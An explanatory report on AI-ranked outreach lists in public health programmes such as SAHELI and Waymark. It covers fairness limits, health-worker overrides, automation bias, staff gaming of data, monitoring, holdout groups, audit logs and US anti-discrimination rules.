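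The three objectives are points on a single scale. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, use the *p-mean*, which for $n$ rewards is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it ranks options as Nash welfare does, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes maximin. In the example above, the even split scores highest at $p = 0.5$, and at $p = -1$ both calls go to the first group. Sarkar and colleagues apply the formula to a different problem, protecting patients who enter a clinical trial early, while the algorithm is still experimenting. A health programme could still use $p$ to state how much total benefit it would give up for equality.

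### Have any of these limits been used in the field?

None of the fair bandit methods above appears to have been used to decide who got a real call. The limits SAHELI used in deployment were much simpler, such as the minimum gap between calls to the same woman.

Killian and colleagues assume that the programme already knows how each person responds to calls. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, drop this assumption and build the fairness objective into the training of the prediction model. On artificial and real datasets, they report much greater equity with a small loss of total reward.

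Singh, Tambe and Taneja's *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, which uses maternal health data, adds a penalty that grows as the women selected for calls differ more from the whole enrolled population. The penalty applies whether a group is over-represented or under-represented, which may not be what a charity wants. For example, SAHELI favoured women with no schooling, as ARMMAN wanted, but the penalty would push their share of calls back towards their share of enrolments.

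Any limit defined by group also needs data on who belongs to each group. ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, so *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* uses education and income as markers of disadvantage, chosen with public health experts. A guarantee based on these markers could still leave out women of a particular caste if their schooling and income were typical.

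One related system has been piloted in the field, but it divides budgets and doesn't rank patients. Songserm, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026), in *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built it for a health region of 4.6 million people in Thailand. It produces a set of possible budgets for nutrition, mental health, risky behaviour and accident prevention, and officials make the final choice. Its safety checks, including expert review, ruled out 47 candidate policies as harmful. In simulation, the Gini index of health inequality fell from 0.243 to 0.187. For the 12-month pilot, they report a 23.1-point rise in a composite health score and 91% acceptance among stakeholders, but their summary of the pilot gives no figure for inequality.

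## What happens when a health worker disagrees with the list?

Even when designers choose the limits well, a health worker will sometimes know that the software is wrong about a patient. The woman at the top of the list may have gone to her parents' village without her phone, or a patient due for help with his diabetes may have just lost his flat. In some programmes, the worker has to follow the list anyway. In others, she can depart from it without telling anyone, or use an *override*, a feature that lets her do something other than what the software recommends and records that she did.

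### Everyone on the list gets a call

SAHELI had no override. According to Verma and colleagues, health workers called everyone on the weekly list, and nobody intervened manually in how the system ran.

Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, describe what this was like for the callers. Over six weeks in 2022, they conducted 24 interviews, two focus groups and about 90 hours of observation, involving 32 people at ARMMAN and four at Google. (The article gives both organisations pseudonyms, and its authors include staff from each.) Some callers worked in ARMMAN's call centre, while others were supervisors at government hospitals who also registered women for the service. According to the deployment paper, an app divided the list among callers at random, but Ismail and colleagues found that ARMMAN's staff assigned the women through a website. Staff assigned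 women who had registered at a hospital to the supervisor there, and divided only the rest at random among call-centre staff.

The callers knew things that the model could not get from registration forms. Many women moved to their parents' home around the ninth month and lost access to the phone. A team leader estimated that husbands answered about 40% of the calls. Hospital supervisors had often met the women in person, and more of the supervisors' calls got through.

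Callers could make practical fixes, such as changing the time slot, and could stop the automated messages if the family asked. One supervisor reached a man who was still getting the messages after his wife had died in childbirth. But callers couldn't take a woman off the list or give her call to somebody else.

After each call, the callers filled in a short survey about the outcome, and after three failed attempts, they marked the call as unsuccessful. Neither paper mentions a way for them to record that the algorithm had made a poor choice. Google's developers were adding call outcomes to the next version of the model, so some of the callers' knowledge was due to reach it indirectly. The developers were also trying to explain early results from a follow-up trial, in which newer models had a smaller advantage over calling in rotation than the 2021 model did.

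Staff had more influence over the rules than over individual decisions. The researchers learned from health workers during field visits about network outages that made women's listening appear to rise or collapse overnight. They then removed groups of women from the training data if their average listening changed by more than 20% within a week.

ARMMAN kept the AI in the background so that callers would remain in charge of their conversations, but this may leave callers misunderstanding the list. Verma and colleagues quote a health worker who said, "we know we are targeting those who need this call the most". But the Whittle index ranks women by how much a call would change their listening. A caller who expects a ranking by need may therefore see a mistake where there isn't one, or trust the list for the wrong reason.

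### A ranked list from an unnamed method

Care teams at Providence had instructions to concentrate on the top 30% of each monthly list, but they did not know whether it ranked patients by risk or by benefit. This blinding made sense for the study, because staff who knew which list was new might have tried harder with it. But it also made errors difficult to recognise, because a fairly healthy patient with one new diagnosis looks out of place at the top of a risk ranking but may belong at the top of a benefit ranking.

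The teams met patients in places such as barber shops, food banks and homeless shelters, and wrote a care plan with each patient. Sheth and colleagues don't list housing or food among the inputs to the benefit score. A worker who learns at a food bank that a patient is about to be evicted knows something the score doesn't take into account.

Staff chose what help to offer and recorded completed encounters in the programme's health records. Nothing in the article suggests that the software stopped them from contacting patients out of order. Sheth and colleagues report similar rates of outreach and engagement in the two groups of clinics, but they don't report how closely staff followed the lists' order. If staff often departed from it, the large difference in hospital visits is even harder to attribute to the ranking.

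### The override Waymark proposes

For the SARSA model, Basu and colleagues propose showing the worker a recommended action with reasons, a confidence indicator and an easy way to override it. The programme would record which recommendations staff accepted and review the overrides for signs of bias. An escalation procedure would cover cases where a recommendation conflicted with clinical judgement or the patient's wishes. No care team has used any of these measures, so there are no overrides to study.

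Another method would have to supply the reasons, because the model's neural network doesn't produce them. The estimated value wouldn't work as the confidence indicator, since a high value can rest on almost no examples, as it did for substance use support. The measure of disagreement between models in one of Waymark's September 2025 papers would be a better starting point.

Health workers would probably override recommendations often. A team that made the same choices as before would override at least 44 of every 100. The simulated 12-point fall in acute care events assumes that staff follow every recommendation. If they followed a random half of them, the fall would be closer to 6 points, even if the simulation is otherwise right.

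Programmes can also let staff make the final selection. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* describes a US programme in which an algorithm searches insurance claims for patients who may be at high risk. Doctors and nurse care managers then decide which of these patients to refer. Staff can remove a patient who doesn't need the programme, but they can't add one the algorithm missed.

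### When do overrides help more patients?

A health worker can follow a wrong recommendation because it came from the software, which is called *automation bias*, or she can reject a correct one. Training that makes her more suspicious of the software should reduce the first mistake but may increase the second.

Suppose a model recommends one kind of help for each of 100 patients, and only one kind would work for each. Two invented workers, Nadia and Ruth, both replace 40% of the wrong recommendations with the right help. Nadia also rejects 10% of the right recommendations, while Ruth rejects 30%. The table shows how many patients get the help that works.

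| | Model right for 70 patients | Model right for 90 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 70 | 90 |
| Nadia | 75 | 85 |
| Ruth | 61 | 67 |

With the weaker model, Nadia corrects 12 of the 30 wrong recommendations and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones, a net gain of 5 patients. With the better model, she corrects only 4 and spoils 9. In general, overrides help more patients when

$$c\,(1-a) > f\,a,$$

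where $a$ is the share of recommendations that are right, $c$ is the share of wrong ones that the worker corrects, and $f$ is the share of right ones that she rejects. For Nadia, the two sides are equal when the model is right 80% of the time. If an update raises its accuracy above that, she will start to do harm unless she changes how she works.

A real programme won't know these numbers, but it could find out whether overrides help by randomising some disagreements. When a worker wants to override the model and both options are acceptable, the software would choose at random which to follow. If acute care events occur in about half of cases, the programme would need about 390 disagreements in each group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. A worker with a strong reason to override, such as a patient's eviction notice, should be able to do so without randomisation.

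For a list of phone calls, the value of an override also depends on who gets the call instead. In the first section, a call raised Meena's chance of listening next week by 0.30 and Lata's by 0.05. Suppose a caller suspects that Meena has left her phone behind, which would make a call to her useless. Calling Lata instead gains 0.05 if the caller is right and loses 0.25 if she is wrong, so she should switch only if she is more than 83% sure.

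But if the next woman on the list has an index of 0.28, switching gains 0.28 if the caller is right and loses 0.02 if the caller is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the caller is at least 7% sure. SAHELI had only 40 different scores for thousands of women, so a replacement would often have had the same score. Letting callers pass over a few women each week would have reduced the expected benefit only slightly, provided the software chose the replacements, since callers couldn't see who had just missed the list.

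### "A machine can never be wrong"

No published study appears to have measured how often community health workers or care managers override a ranked list and how this affects their patients. SAHELI's call records can't be used to measure this, because an unanswered call doesn't show that the caller disagreed with the list. The closest evidence comes from studies of how workers react to other kinds of AI.

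Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. The women had an average of 14 years' experience, and most had never heard of AI. Each tried a mock-up of an app for diagnosing jaundice in newborns on a baby doll the researchers had coloured yellow. The app gave a diagnosis the researchers had chosen in advance, then showed two pictures meant to explain it.

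The workers tended to treat the app's diagnosis as a fact, like a thermometer reading. One said, "a machine can never be wrong". When the app's explanations contradicted their intuition, they doubted their own knowledge of jaundice instead of the app.

Almost all the workers found these explanations confusing, though explanations are supposed to help people catch mistakes. One used yellow highlighting to mark the parts of the picture that had contributed to the diagnosis, but workers thought it showed where the baby had jaundice. Another showed three pictures in order of the model's confidence in each level of severity, and some workers thought they showed one baby getting steadily worse. Most workers already trusted the app, and the explanations made them trust it more.

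This is a warning for Waymark's proposal, which relies on reasons and confidence indicators to help staff decide when to override a recommendation. It doesn't show how often Waymark's staff would follow bad advice, because the workers studied had no real patient in front of them and were diagnosing jaundice from a photo, which is unlike choosing whom to call. Waymark's staff may also be more used to such software. A plain sentence such as "recommended because she missed two prescriptions" might work better than a coloured picture, but a programme would need to test it with its own staff, including on cases where the recommendation is wrong.

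Lacking direct evidence from community programmes, Ismail and colleagues cite other research, including work on clinical decision aids, in which people deferred to AI. They suggest showing callers more about how each woman listens, but warn that this could also lead callers to defer to the system. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI role-play training for community health workers in rural India, warns that such systems could become "persuasive authorities" in conversations about family planning, and argues that an informed refusal should count as a legitimate outcome. The same should apply to a recommended call or service. If a patient understands the offer and declines it, the programme should record her choice separately from disagreements by the worker, or it will look as if the worker rejected the advice.

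### What can a model learn from an override?

A health worker who overrides the list may have information the model lacks. For example, if callers keep skipping women in their ninth month because the women have gone to their parents' homes, the programme could ask for a second phone number at registration or call earlier in the pregnancy. The software needs to record the reason for each override, because the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether workers had information the model lacked or simply disliked the software.

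Good overrides can look like mistakes when the reasons for them are unknown, just as housing help looked harmful in the invented example from an earlier section. If a worker overrides the model only for patients she knows are facing eviction, those patients may have more acute care events than the rest, even if every override lowered the patient's risk.

The opposite danger is that a model learns to copy unfair overrides. Callers understandably prefer women who pick up the phone, because Ismail and colleagues found that unanswered calls lowered callers' morale, and ARMMAN monitored the share of calls that got through. If SAHELI had allowed overrides, some callers might have skipped women who share a phone, even though the programme particularly wanted to reach them.

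Suppose callers skip 40% of listed women who share a phone and 10% of those who have their own. The programme retrains the model after each round so that the next list of 200 women has the same mix of shared and own phones as the women staff called.

| Round | Listed (shared phone, own phone) | Called (shared phone, own phone) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100 | 60, 90 |
| 2 | 80, 120 | 48, 108 |
| 3 | 62, 138 | 37, 125 |

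By the third round, calls to women who share a phone have fallen by more than a third, although the callers' behaviour and the benefit of a call haven't changed. The programme also has fewer records that could show the model was wrong about these women.

SARSA wouldn't copy overrides so directly, because it learns from the outcomes that follow each action. But it estimates the value of each action as if staff will keep choosing later actions as they did in the records, so a habit of overriding certain recommendations would affect the estimated values of earlier actions. Basu and colleagues recommend retraining the model every year and reviewing overrides for signs that the algorithm is biased. The review should also examine the staff's choices. If workers override recommendations twice as often for Black patients as for White patients, the model or the workers may be misjudging the Black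 patients, and the override rate alone won't show which.

### Changing the data to change the recommendation

A worker who dislikes a recommendation can also change the patient's data in the software. Basu and colleagues call this *gaming* and warn that staff may learn which entries produce the recommendation they want. For example, if the model recommends watchful waiting but the worker wants food assistance for the patient, she might record that the patient is short of food to change the recommendation.

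Entering false information to get a different recommendation does more damage than openly overriding the list. The programme counts the case as agreement, and other staff may rely on the false entry in the patient's file. If a health worker records that a patient is short of food when she has plenty, and she stays well, the next version of the model will learn that food assistance worked for someone short of food.

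Staff who disagree with the list have little reason to change the data behind it if overriding is quick and has no penalty. Basu and colleagues want overrides to be easy, but they also recommend tracking how often each team member accepts the recommendations. This could help managers find staff who need training. But if managers treat a high acceptance rate as good performance, they will give staff a reason to change the data instead of admitting that they disagree.

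Basu and colleagues propose randomised audits to detect gaming, without saying how they would work. One way would be to select entries at random and have someone else check them with the patient. If a share $p$ of a worker's entries are false, the chance that an audit of $n$ entries finds at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of entries are false, checking 10 at random would find at least one false entry about 40% of the time, and checking 60 would do so about 95% of the time. Checking 60 entries for every worker would be a lot of work for a small programme, so it might only be able to estimate the error rate of a whole team. Random selection still prevents workers from predicting which entries will be checked, and keeps the programme from investigating only the workers whom managers already distrust.

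A false entry may be an honest mistake rather than gaming. Honest mistakes should be about as common whether or not they lead to the recommendation the worker prefers, while deliberate changes would mostly lead to it. Auditors could also look for entries changed just after someone saw a recommendation. The auditor still has to ask the patient, because many of these changes will be legitimate. For example, a patient may first mention having no food at home during a conversation about the recommendation.

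Patient data can depend heavily on staff judgement even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system, as SAHELI's registration records show. Ismail and colleagues found that most hospital supervisors didn't ask women about their income. They estimated it from the husband's job, or from details such as education and the type of phone, and the model used the estimate to help decide who got a call. ARMMAN later changed the form to ask for the husband's occupation instead. It also began asking women to confirm their phone numbers by ringing the service when they joined, so the record of the number no longer depended on a supervisor writing it down correctly.

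## How is a running system monitored and audited?

Patient records can also be wrong even when nobody has entered anything false. Network outages, for example, distorted SAHELI's listening data. A woman whose phone has no signal can't listen to a message, so SAHELI records her as not engaging that week, and a model trained on such records will treat the outage as part of her normal behaviour. Verma and colleagues first noticed the problem as unexplained spikes in trials before the launch.

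### Network outages and a changed database

The team's 20% filter uses each group's average listening over three weeks, moving that window forward one week at a time, rather than comparing one week directly with the next.

Averaging makes the filter tolerant of small outages. Suppose 60% of a group normally listen, and an outage cuts off one woman in five for a week. Listening falls to 48%, but the three-week average falls only to 56%, so the group stays in. A total outage would bring the average down to 40%, a relative fall of a third, and the filter would remove the group. (If the 20% means percentage points, even a total outage would only just reach the limit.)

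Verma and colleagues describe the filter only for training data. An outage while the system is in use could still distort that week's list, because the system would count women without a signal as non-listeners. In the first week of the 2021 trial, every call chosen by index went to a non-listener. Health workers could therefore spend calls on women who would start listening again as soon as the network recovered.

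On another occasion, SAHELI produced poor results because the format of ARMMAN's database had changed. The researchers improved documentation and communication and tightened testing. They also involved ARMMAN's staff more closely in checking the output, because staff who know the programme are better at spotting implausible results.

A data fault can be hard to see because the software still produces a full list. For example, if a database starts storing call lengths in minutes instead of seconds, a woman who hears a whole two-minute message has a 2 in her record. That is below the 30-second threshold, so she counts as not engaging. So does everyone else, but the system still picks 1,000 women. A weekly check on the share of women counted as engaging would catch this.

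In the deployment paper, Verma and colleagues report that SAHELI had needed no manual intervention or updates, though they reviewed it regularly with ARMMAN. The paper's web references date from August 2022, four months after launch, so the report covers a short period. It shows that the software was reliable, but the probabilities behind the list can go out of date even if the list arrives on time every Monday. To detect this, someone must compare the predictions with what women later do, and the paper gives no schedule for doing so and no threshold at which staff would stop using the list.

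### Alarms in two live trials

The most detailed published monitoring methods come from trials of phone apps that used reinforcement learning to decide when to prompt people. Oralytics encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, and MiWaves sent 122 people aged 18 to 25 prompts meant to reduce their cannabis use. Unlike SAHELI, both algorithms kept learning during their trials, Oralytics weekly and MiWaves daily.

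Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, sort faults into three levels.

| Level | What the fault affects | Example from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Red | People's experience, or whether the data are usable | The server ran out of memory and the system crashed |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or personalise | Requests for app data failed once more people had joined |
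| Green | Later analysis, unless someone documents the fault | Some people's phones received a blank schedule of prompts |

Red and yellow faults trigger an email to the developers. Both trials had *fallbacks*, procedures agreed in advance for when something breaks. If the algorithm couldn't choose, the system sent a prompt with a probability of one half. If data arrived damaged, the algorithm left them out of its next update. Oralytics also prepared a schedule each morning for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could use the last one it had received.

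On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them. Because of this mismatch, some people got prompts chosen for somebody else. The developers fixed the fault within a day and classed it as yellow. That is reasonable for a motivational message, but the same mix-up in Waymark's system could send one patient's housing help to another and should count as red.

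Automatic checks didn't find every problem. Staff discovered the blank schedules when they saw on a dashboard that very few people had upcoming prompts. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system hadn't waited long enough for its output.

A calling programme could easily copy much of this. It could fall back on calling women in order of enrolment, and its dashboard could show how many women were on the list, how many came from each cluster and how many got a call. These checks show whether the software works as its designers intended, but not whether the ranking is good.

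### Women who never get a call

A ranking can also stay wrong because it affects what data the programme collects. If health workers don't call a woman, the programme learns only how she behaves without a call, so it can go on underestimating how much a call would help her.

Take two invented clusters of women who have stopped listening. Without a call, 20% of each cluster would listen next week.

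| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the early records | 200 | 10 |
| Listened after a call | 40% | 30% |
| Estimated benefit of a call | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| True benefit | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A call would actually get half the women in cluster B to listen, but only 3 of the first 10 responded. Three or fewer responses would happen by chance about one time in six. If staff can make 100 calls a week and cluster A has enough women to fill the list, all the calls go to A. Those calls gain 20 listeners a week, while the same number of calls to B would have gained 30.

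The new records contain no calls to B's women, so retraining doesn't correct the underestimate, which can last indefinitely. If the early results had made B look too good, the staff would have called B's women and the error would have shown up within weeks.

In the 2021 trial, Mate and colleagues divided women into 40 clusters. The calls chosen by index went to women from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, while the calls made in rotation covered 20. Some clusters had no past calls in the records, so the researchers had to fill in the missing probabilities with a rule of thumb.

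### What random calls cost

The usual remedy is to choose at random who gets a few of the calls. Suppose the programme does this for 5 of its 100 weekly calls, picking from the two equally sized clusters. Cluster B then gets about 10 random calls in four weeks. If half the women respond, B's record improves to 8 out of 20, level with A's. After 40 weeks, B has had about 100 random calls, and there is about a 95% chance that its estimate is above A's. If the programme updated its estimates every week, the switch would probably come sooner, because B would start getting the other 95 calls as soon as its estimate moved ahead.

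If the early estimate for B was right after all, each random call gains an average of 0.15 listeners instead of 0.20, so five random calls a week lose a quarter of a listener. That is much less than the ten listeners the programme could lose without random calls.

Random calls would reduce the benefit more in real programmes. The 2021 trial saved 39 weeks of listening per 100 index calls and 6 per 100 rotation calls. At those rates, making 50 of SAHELI's 1,000 weekly calls at random would have saved roughly 17 fewer weeks of listening for each week of calls, a loss of 4% of the total benefit. If those random calls had been spread evenly over SAHELI's 40 combinations of cluster and state, they would have provided about 65 examples of each in a year, enough to estimate a response rate to within about 12 percentage points. They would be more useful if more of them went to combinations with few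 past calls.

Oralytics built randomness into every decision. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the probability of sending a prompt as

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{[1+c\,e^{-bx}]^{k}},$$

where $x$ is the estimated advantage of a prompt, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve. However large or small the advantage, the probability stays between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, which are above 0 and below 1. The records therefore always contain both actions, and researchers know the exact chance of each, as off-policy evaluation requires.

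The programme can't make enough phone calls to guarantee every woman a high minimum chance of receiving one. Giving each of 20,000 women even a 10% chance every week would take 2,000 calls a week, twice SAHELI's budget.

### SAHELI's holdout group

Random calls show what the programme is missing among women it passes over, but measuring its effect on the women it picks requires a similar group that gets no live calls. SAHELI had such a holdout group at launch. Verma and colleagues spent 12 weeks following 5,000 women who had registered between February and April 2022, and compared them with 5,000 who had registered in the same months and got no live calls. The two groups had similar backgrounds and equal numbers of listeners at the start.

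The SAHELI group had 30.5% fewer engagement drops than the holdout group. This was about 300 extra instances of engagement over three months, which implies about 980 drops in the holdout group. The SAHELI group also listened for 60,000 seconds longer in total, or 12 seconds per woman. The paper describes this as 46.4% more exposure to the messages, which probably means that the calls prevented 46.4% of the decline in listening time. It can't mean 46.4% more total listening time, because the holdout group would then have averaged only 26 seconds per woman over the three months.

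The paper gives no confidence intervals. It describes the groups as similar but doesn't say that the researchers assigned women to them at random. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the ranking, because it has no rotation group like the one in 2021.

A single cohort can't reveal a later decline either. The team ran further trials with control groups, and in one of them the older model prevented far fewer drops per call than it had in 2021. A standing holdout could detect such a decline without a new trial, if the programme kept adding new women to it.

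If ARMMAN had held out 5% of new enrolments from calls, the held-out group would have grown by 1,000 women a month. The ranking would have picked about 200 of each month's 1,000 for a call, and these are the women to compare with those who were called. ARMMAN could have reliably detected a difference in listening of about 10 percentage points with one month's enrolments, or about 3 points with a year's.

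### Is it fair to withhold calls?

Withholding calls from some women to measure the effect is easier to justify in SAHELI because calls are scarce, though it still means denying those women help the programme believes in. Nearly four in five women would never have got a call anyway, and a call not made to a woman in the holdout goes to the next woman on the list, so the number of calls stays the same. In the 2021 trial, women in the group without extra calls still received every automated message and could ask for a live call.

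*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) makes a similar case for a randomised trial in Johnson County, Kansas, which used a risk model to choose people for mental health outreach. The outreach added to the usual routes to help, which people in the control group could still use. It was also unclear who would benefit most, since people at moderate risk might respond better than those at the highest risk.

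This reply gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Once a programme knows that calls help a certain group of women, leaving some of them out indefinitely is hard to defend. The programme could instead limit each woman's time in the holdout to 12 weeks, or compare two rankings and give everyone the same chance of a call. The reply also fails where help isn't scarce or a delay is dangerous. For example, Waymark couldn't reasonably withhold available housing support from someone facing eviction.

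Retraining a score on patients who were treated because of it can also put later patients at risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which cuts their risk to about 63% of what it would have been, so a risk of 10% falls to about 6.3%. If researchers retrain the score on these women without allowing for the aspirin, it will rate the next woman whose untreated risk is 10% at only 6.3%, and she may not get aspirin.

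Their solution is to update the score using women whose doctors never saw it and treated them according to ordinary guidelines. A larger holdout makes the new score more accurate but leaves more women without one. With $N$ women in total and $n$ in the holdout, the expected cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n),$$

where $k_1$ is the average cost for a woman without a score and $k_2(n)$ the average cost for a woman whose score came from $n$ others. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size came to about 10,000, or 2.6%. This is only an illustration. It uses synthetic data, and the calculation mistakenly treats aspirin as cutting risk to 37% instead of 63%.

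Under the paper's simplest assumptions, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so small programmes have to hold out a larger share. Other things being equal, a population of 4,000, somewhat more than the 3,175 patients in Waymark's SARSA study, would need a holdout of about 1,000.

Waymark's separate risk model, which selects patients for care, is exposed to this problem because successful care lowers the risks it later learns from. SAHELI and the SARSA model are less exposed, since their records show which action each patient received.

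### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose Meena's family asks why nobody called her in a particular week. Rerunning the software today may produce a different ranking if someone has since corrected her delivery date or updated the model. To reconstruct the decision, the programme needs a log made at the time. The log entries below are invented.

| What to record | Meena's entry |
|---|---|
| Data the system used | Not listening; no previous live call; registration details as of that Monday |
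| Versions of the model, code and rules | Model 3, code 3.2, 12-week gap between calls |
| Predictions and score | Cluster 7; 0.20 without a call, 0.50 with one; index 0.30 |
| Rank and cut-off | Tied with 80 women for the last 35 places |
| Chance of selection and random seed | 35 in 80; seed 4417 |
| Recommendation | No call |
| Health worker's action | None |
| Outcome | Not listening the following week |

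The seed is the starting number for the computer's random choices. Without it, nobody could check whether the draw Meena lost was fair. When a woman does get a call, the log should also record the number of attempts, what the worker did and the reason for any override.

The log should also include the women who weren't called, since they are the most likely to ask why. For 20,000 women, the log would grow by about a million rows a year, which an ordinary database can hold. It should identify women by code number, with the list matching codes to names stored separately.

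Oralytics saved most of these fields, including the probability of each action, the random seeds and every change to the code. It also kept the raw sensor data behind the reward, because researchers can't always recover such data later. Neither of the main accounts of SAHELI describes such a log.

A log is also more convincing if nobody can change it without being noticed. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a log for software that handles tasks such as hospital referrals. Each entry preserves the information the system had before it proposed an action, and lists the evidence, the rule versions, the alternatives considered and who approved the result. It also contains a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

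The log's hashes reveal edits but can't stop an administrator from deleting the end of the log. Sending the latest hash to an outside organisation every week would make such deletions detectable. Wu and colleagues have tried their system on past hospital records, but not in live care.

### Recommended checks and reported ones

Basu and colleagues recommend a fuller monitoring plan for the SARSA model than any SAHELI's team has published. Of the two systems, only SAHELI was in service, so the table compares monitoring recommended for the SARSA model with monitoring reported for SAHELI.

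| Check | Recommended for the SARSA model | Reported for SAHELI |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between groups | Every quarter | One analysis after launch, by education and income |
| Retraining | Every year | No updates in the first months; new models in later trials |
| Overrides | Systematic review | No override existed |
| False entries by staff | Randomised audits | None reported |
| Changes in patients or data | Continuous monitoring | Outage filter; regular reviews with ARMMAN |
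| Predictions against outcomes | Regular validation | Holdout cohort in 2022 and later trials |

The recommended intervals don't suit every fault. A changed database format can ruin this week's list, so yearly retraining would come far too late. Quarterly fairness reviews may be too frequent for a small programme. The SARSA study averaged about 400 patients a quarter, including about 47 Black and 53 White patients, so a quarterly review could reliably detect a gap in the two groups' rates of acute care events only if it was about 28 percentage points or more. Four independent reviews a year at the usual 5% significance level would also have a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Reviewing the accumulated data each quarter, with a stricter threshold, would make more sense.

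No independent audit of SAHELI or of Waymark's reinforcement-learning models appears to have been published. Boehmer and colleagues' reanalysis of SAHELI's trial was critical in places, but leaders of the SAHELI project co-wrote it. Ethics boards at Google and ARMMAN approved SAHELI's studies in advance, which is different from checking a system in use.

Outsiders can read the code for both SAHELI and the SARSA model, so an auditor could look for errors in the method. To check whether the right women got calls in a given week, the auditor would also need that week's data and call list, which only ARMMAN could provide.

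## Who is answerable when a recommendation is followed?

An audit can show that a list was wrong, but somebody still has to answer for the harm. Carla and Joan are invented patients. Carla has diabetes and has just lost her flat. The software recommends chronic-condition support, a health worker follows the recommendation, and Carla, who has nowhere to keep her insulin cold, ends up in hospital. Joan is just as ill but falls below the cut-off every month, so nobody rings her, and she ends up in hospital too.

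Most of the decisions that led to these outcomes came well before the last step.

| | Carla, given the wrong help | Joan, never called |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chose the reward and the data the model uses | Chose how to score patients with little in their records |
| Health plan or charity | Paid for the programme and agreed how to judge it | Decided how many calls to pay for |
| Clinic | Supplied records that didn't mention the eviction | Agreed to use the list, and could have referred Joan itself |
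| Supervisor | Decided how freely staff could override | Told staff to work from the top of the list |
| Health worker | Met Carla and could have asked about her housing | Never saw Joan's name |

Programmes divide these roles differently. Google and ARMMAN split them in SAHELI, while Waymark is both developer and care provider, so it can't blame an outside vendor. Basu and colleagues recommend procedures for approving updates to the SARSA model and informing the people affected, but don't say who is responsible for a bad recommendation.

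### Could Joan prove that a call would have helped?

Carla's file shows what the worker did and what happened next. Joan has no such record of a mistake, and she doesn't know there was a list. A log like the one described in the last section would contain her rank, but only the programme could look it up.

Even with the log, she would struggle to prove her case. Suppose a call lowers the risk of an acute care event from 30% to 25% for patients like her. If nobody calls 100 such patients, 30 have an event, and calls would have prevented 5 of those. Assuming calls never cause events, the chance that a call would have prevented Joan's is

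$$\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0}=\frac{0.30-0.25}{0.30}\approx 17\%,$$

where $p_0$ is the risk without a call and $p_1$ the risk with one. US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so on these figures alone Joan would lose unless a call at least halved her risk. She would also have to show that a better ranking would have reached her. If the chance of that was one in two, her 17% falls to about 8%.

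Carla may face similar arithmetic, but she can at least point to a particular decision and say what the worker should have done instead.

The evidence is much stronger for a group than for one patient. If 1,000 patients like Joan missed calls because a faulty score favoured people whom calls didn't help, about 50 avoidable events resulted, though nobody can tell which patients' events were avoidable. A regulator who can examine the whole list is therefore better placed to act than any single patient.

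### The US rule on discrimination

The US regulation that comes closest to covering these rankings is 45 CFR 92.210, a 2024 rule against discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". It applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The government's online text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these tools as any, automated or not, that an organisation covered by the law uses to support clinical decision-making.

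Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. The other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

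State Medicaid programmes are covered, as are health plans and clinics that receive federal funds. Waymark is probably covered too, because the definition includes organisations that receive federal assistance indirectly, and Waymark's money comes through Medicaid plans.

These organisations have to look for tools like the benefit model at Providence. Sheth and colleagues list age, sex, race and ethnicity among its inputs. Using them triggers the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination, though it doesn't automatically break the rule. The researchers took a reasonable first step by comparing the model's errors across groups, and they reported no differences.

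A search for tools that use inputs such as race can still miss a biased one, such as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which didn't use race. The US health department accepts in its explanation of the rule against discrimination (Federal Register, 2024) that indirect measures can cause illegal discrimination, but it doesn't require organisations to identify every tool that uses them or to obtain a developer's training data. If organisations have reason to suspect a problem, the department expects them to check public sources or ask the developer.

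It is less clear whether an outreach list counts as a decision support tool. The department exempts tools for patient scheduling and staffing, but only if they are unrelated to clinical decisions that affect care. Waymark's SARSA model appears to be covered because it chooses between mental health support and other kinds of help. A list that only sets the order of phone calls is closer to scheduling, although at Providence the order could affect how soon a patient spoke to a pharmacist or therapist. No court appears to have decided the question.

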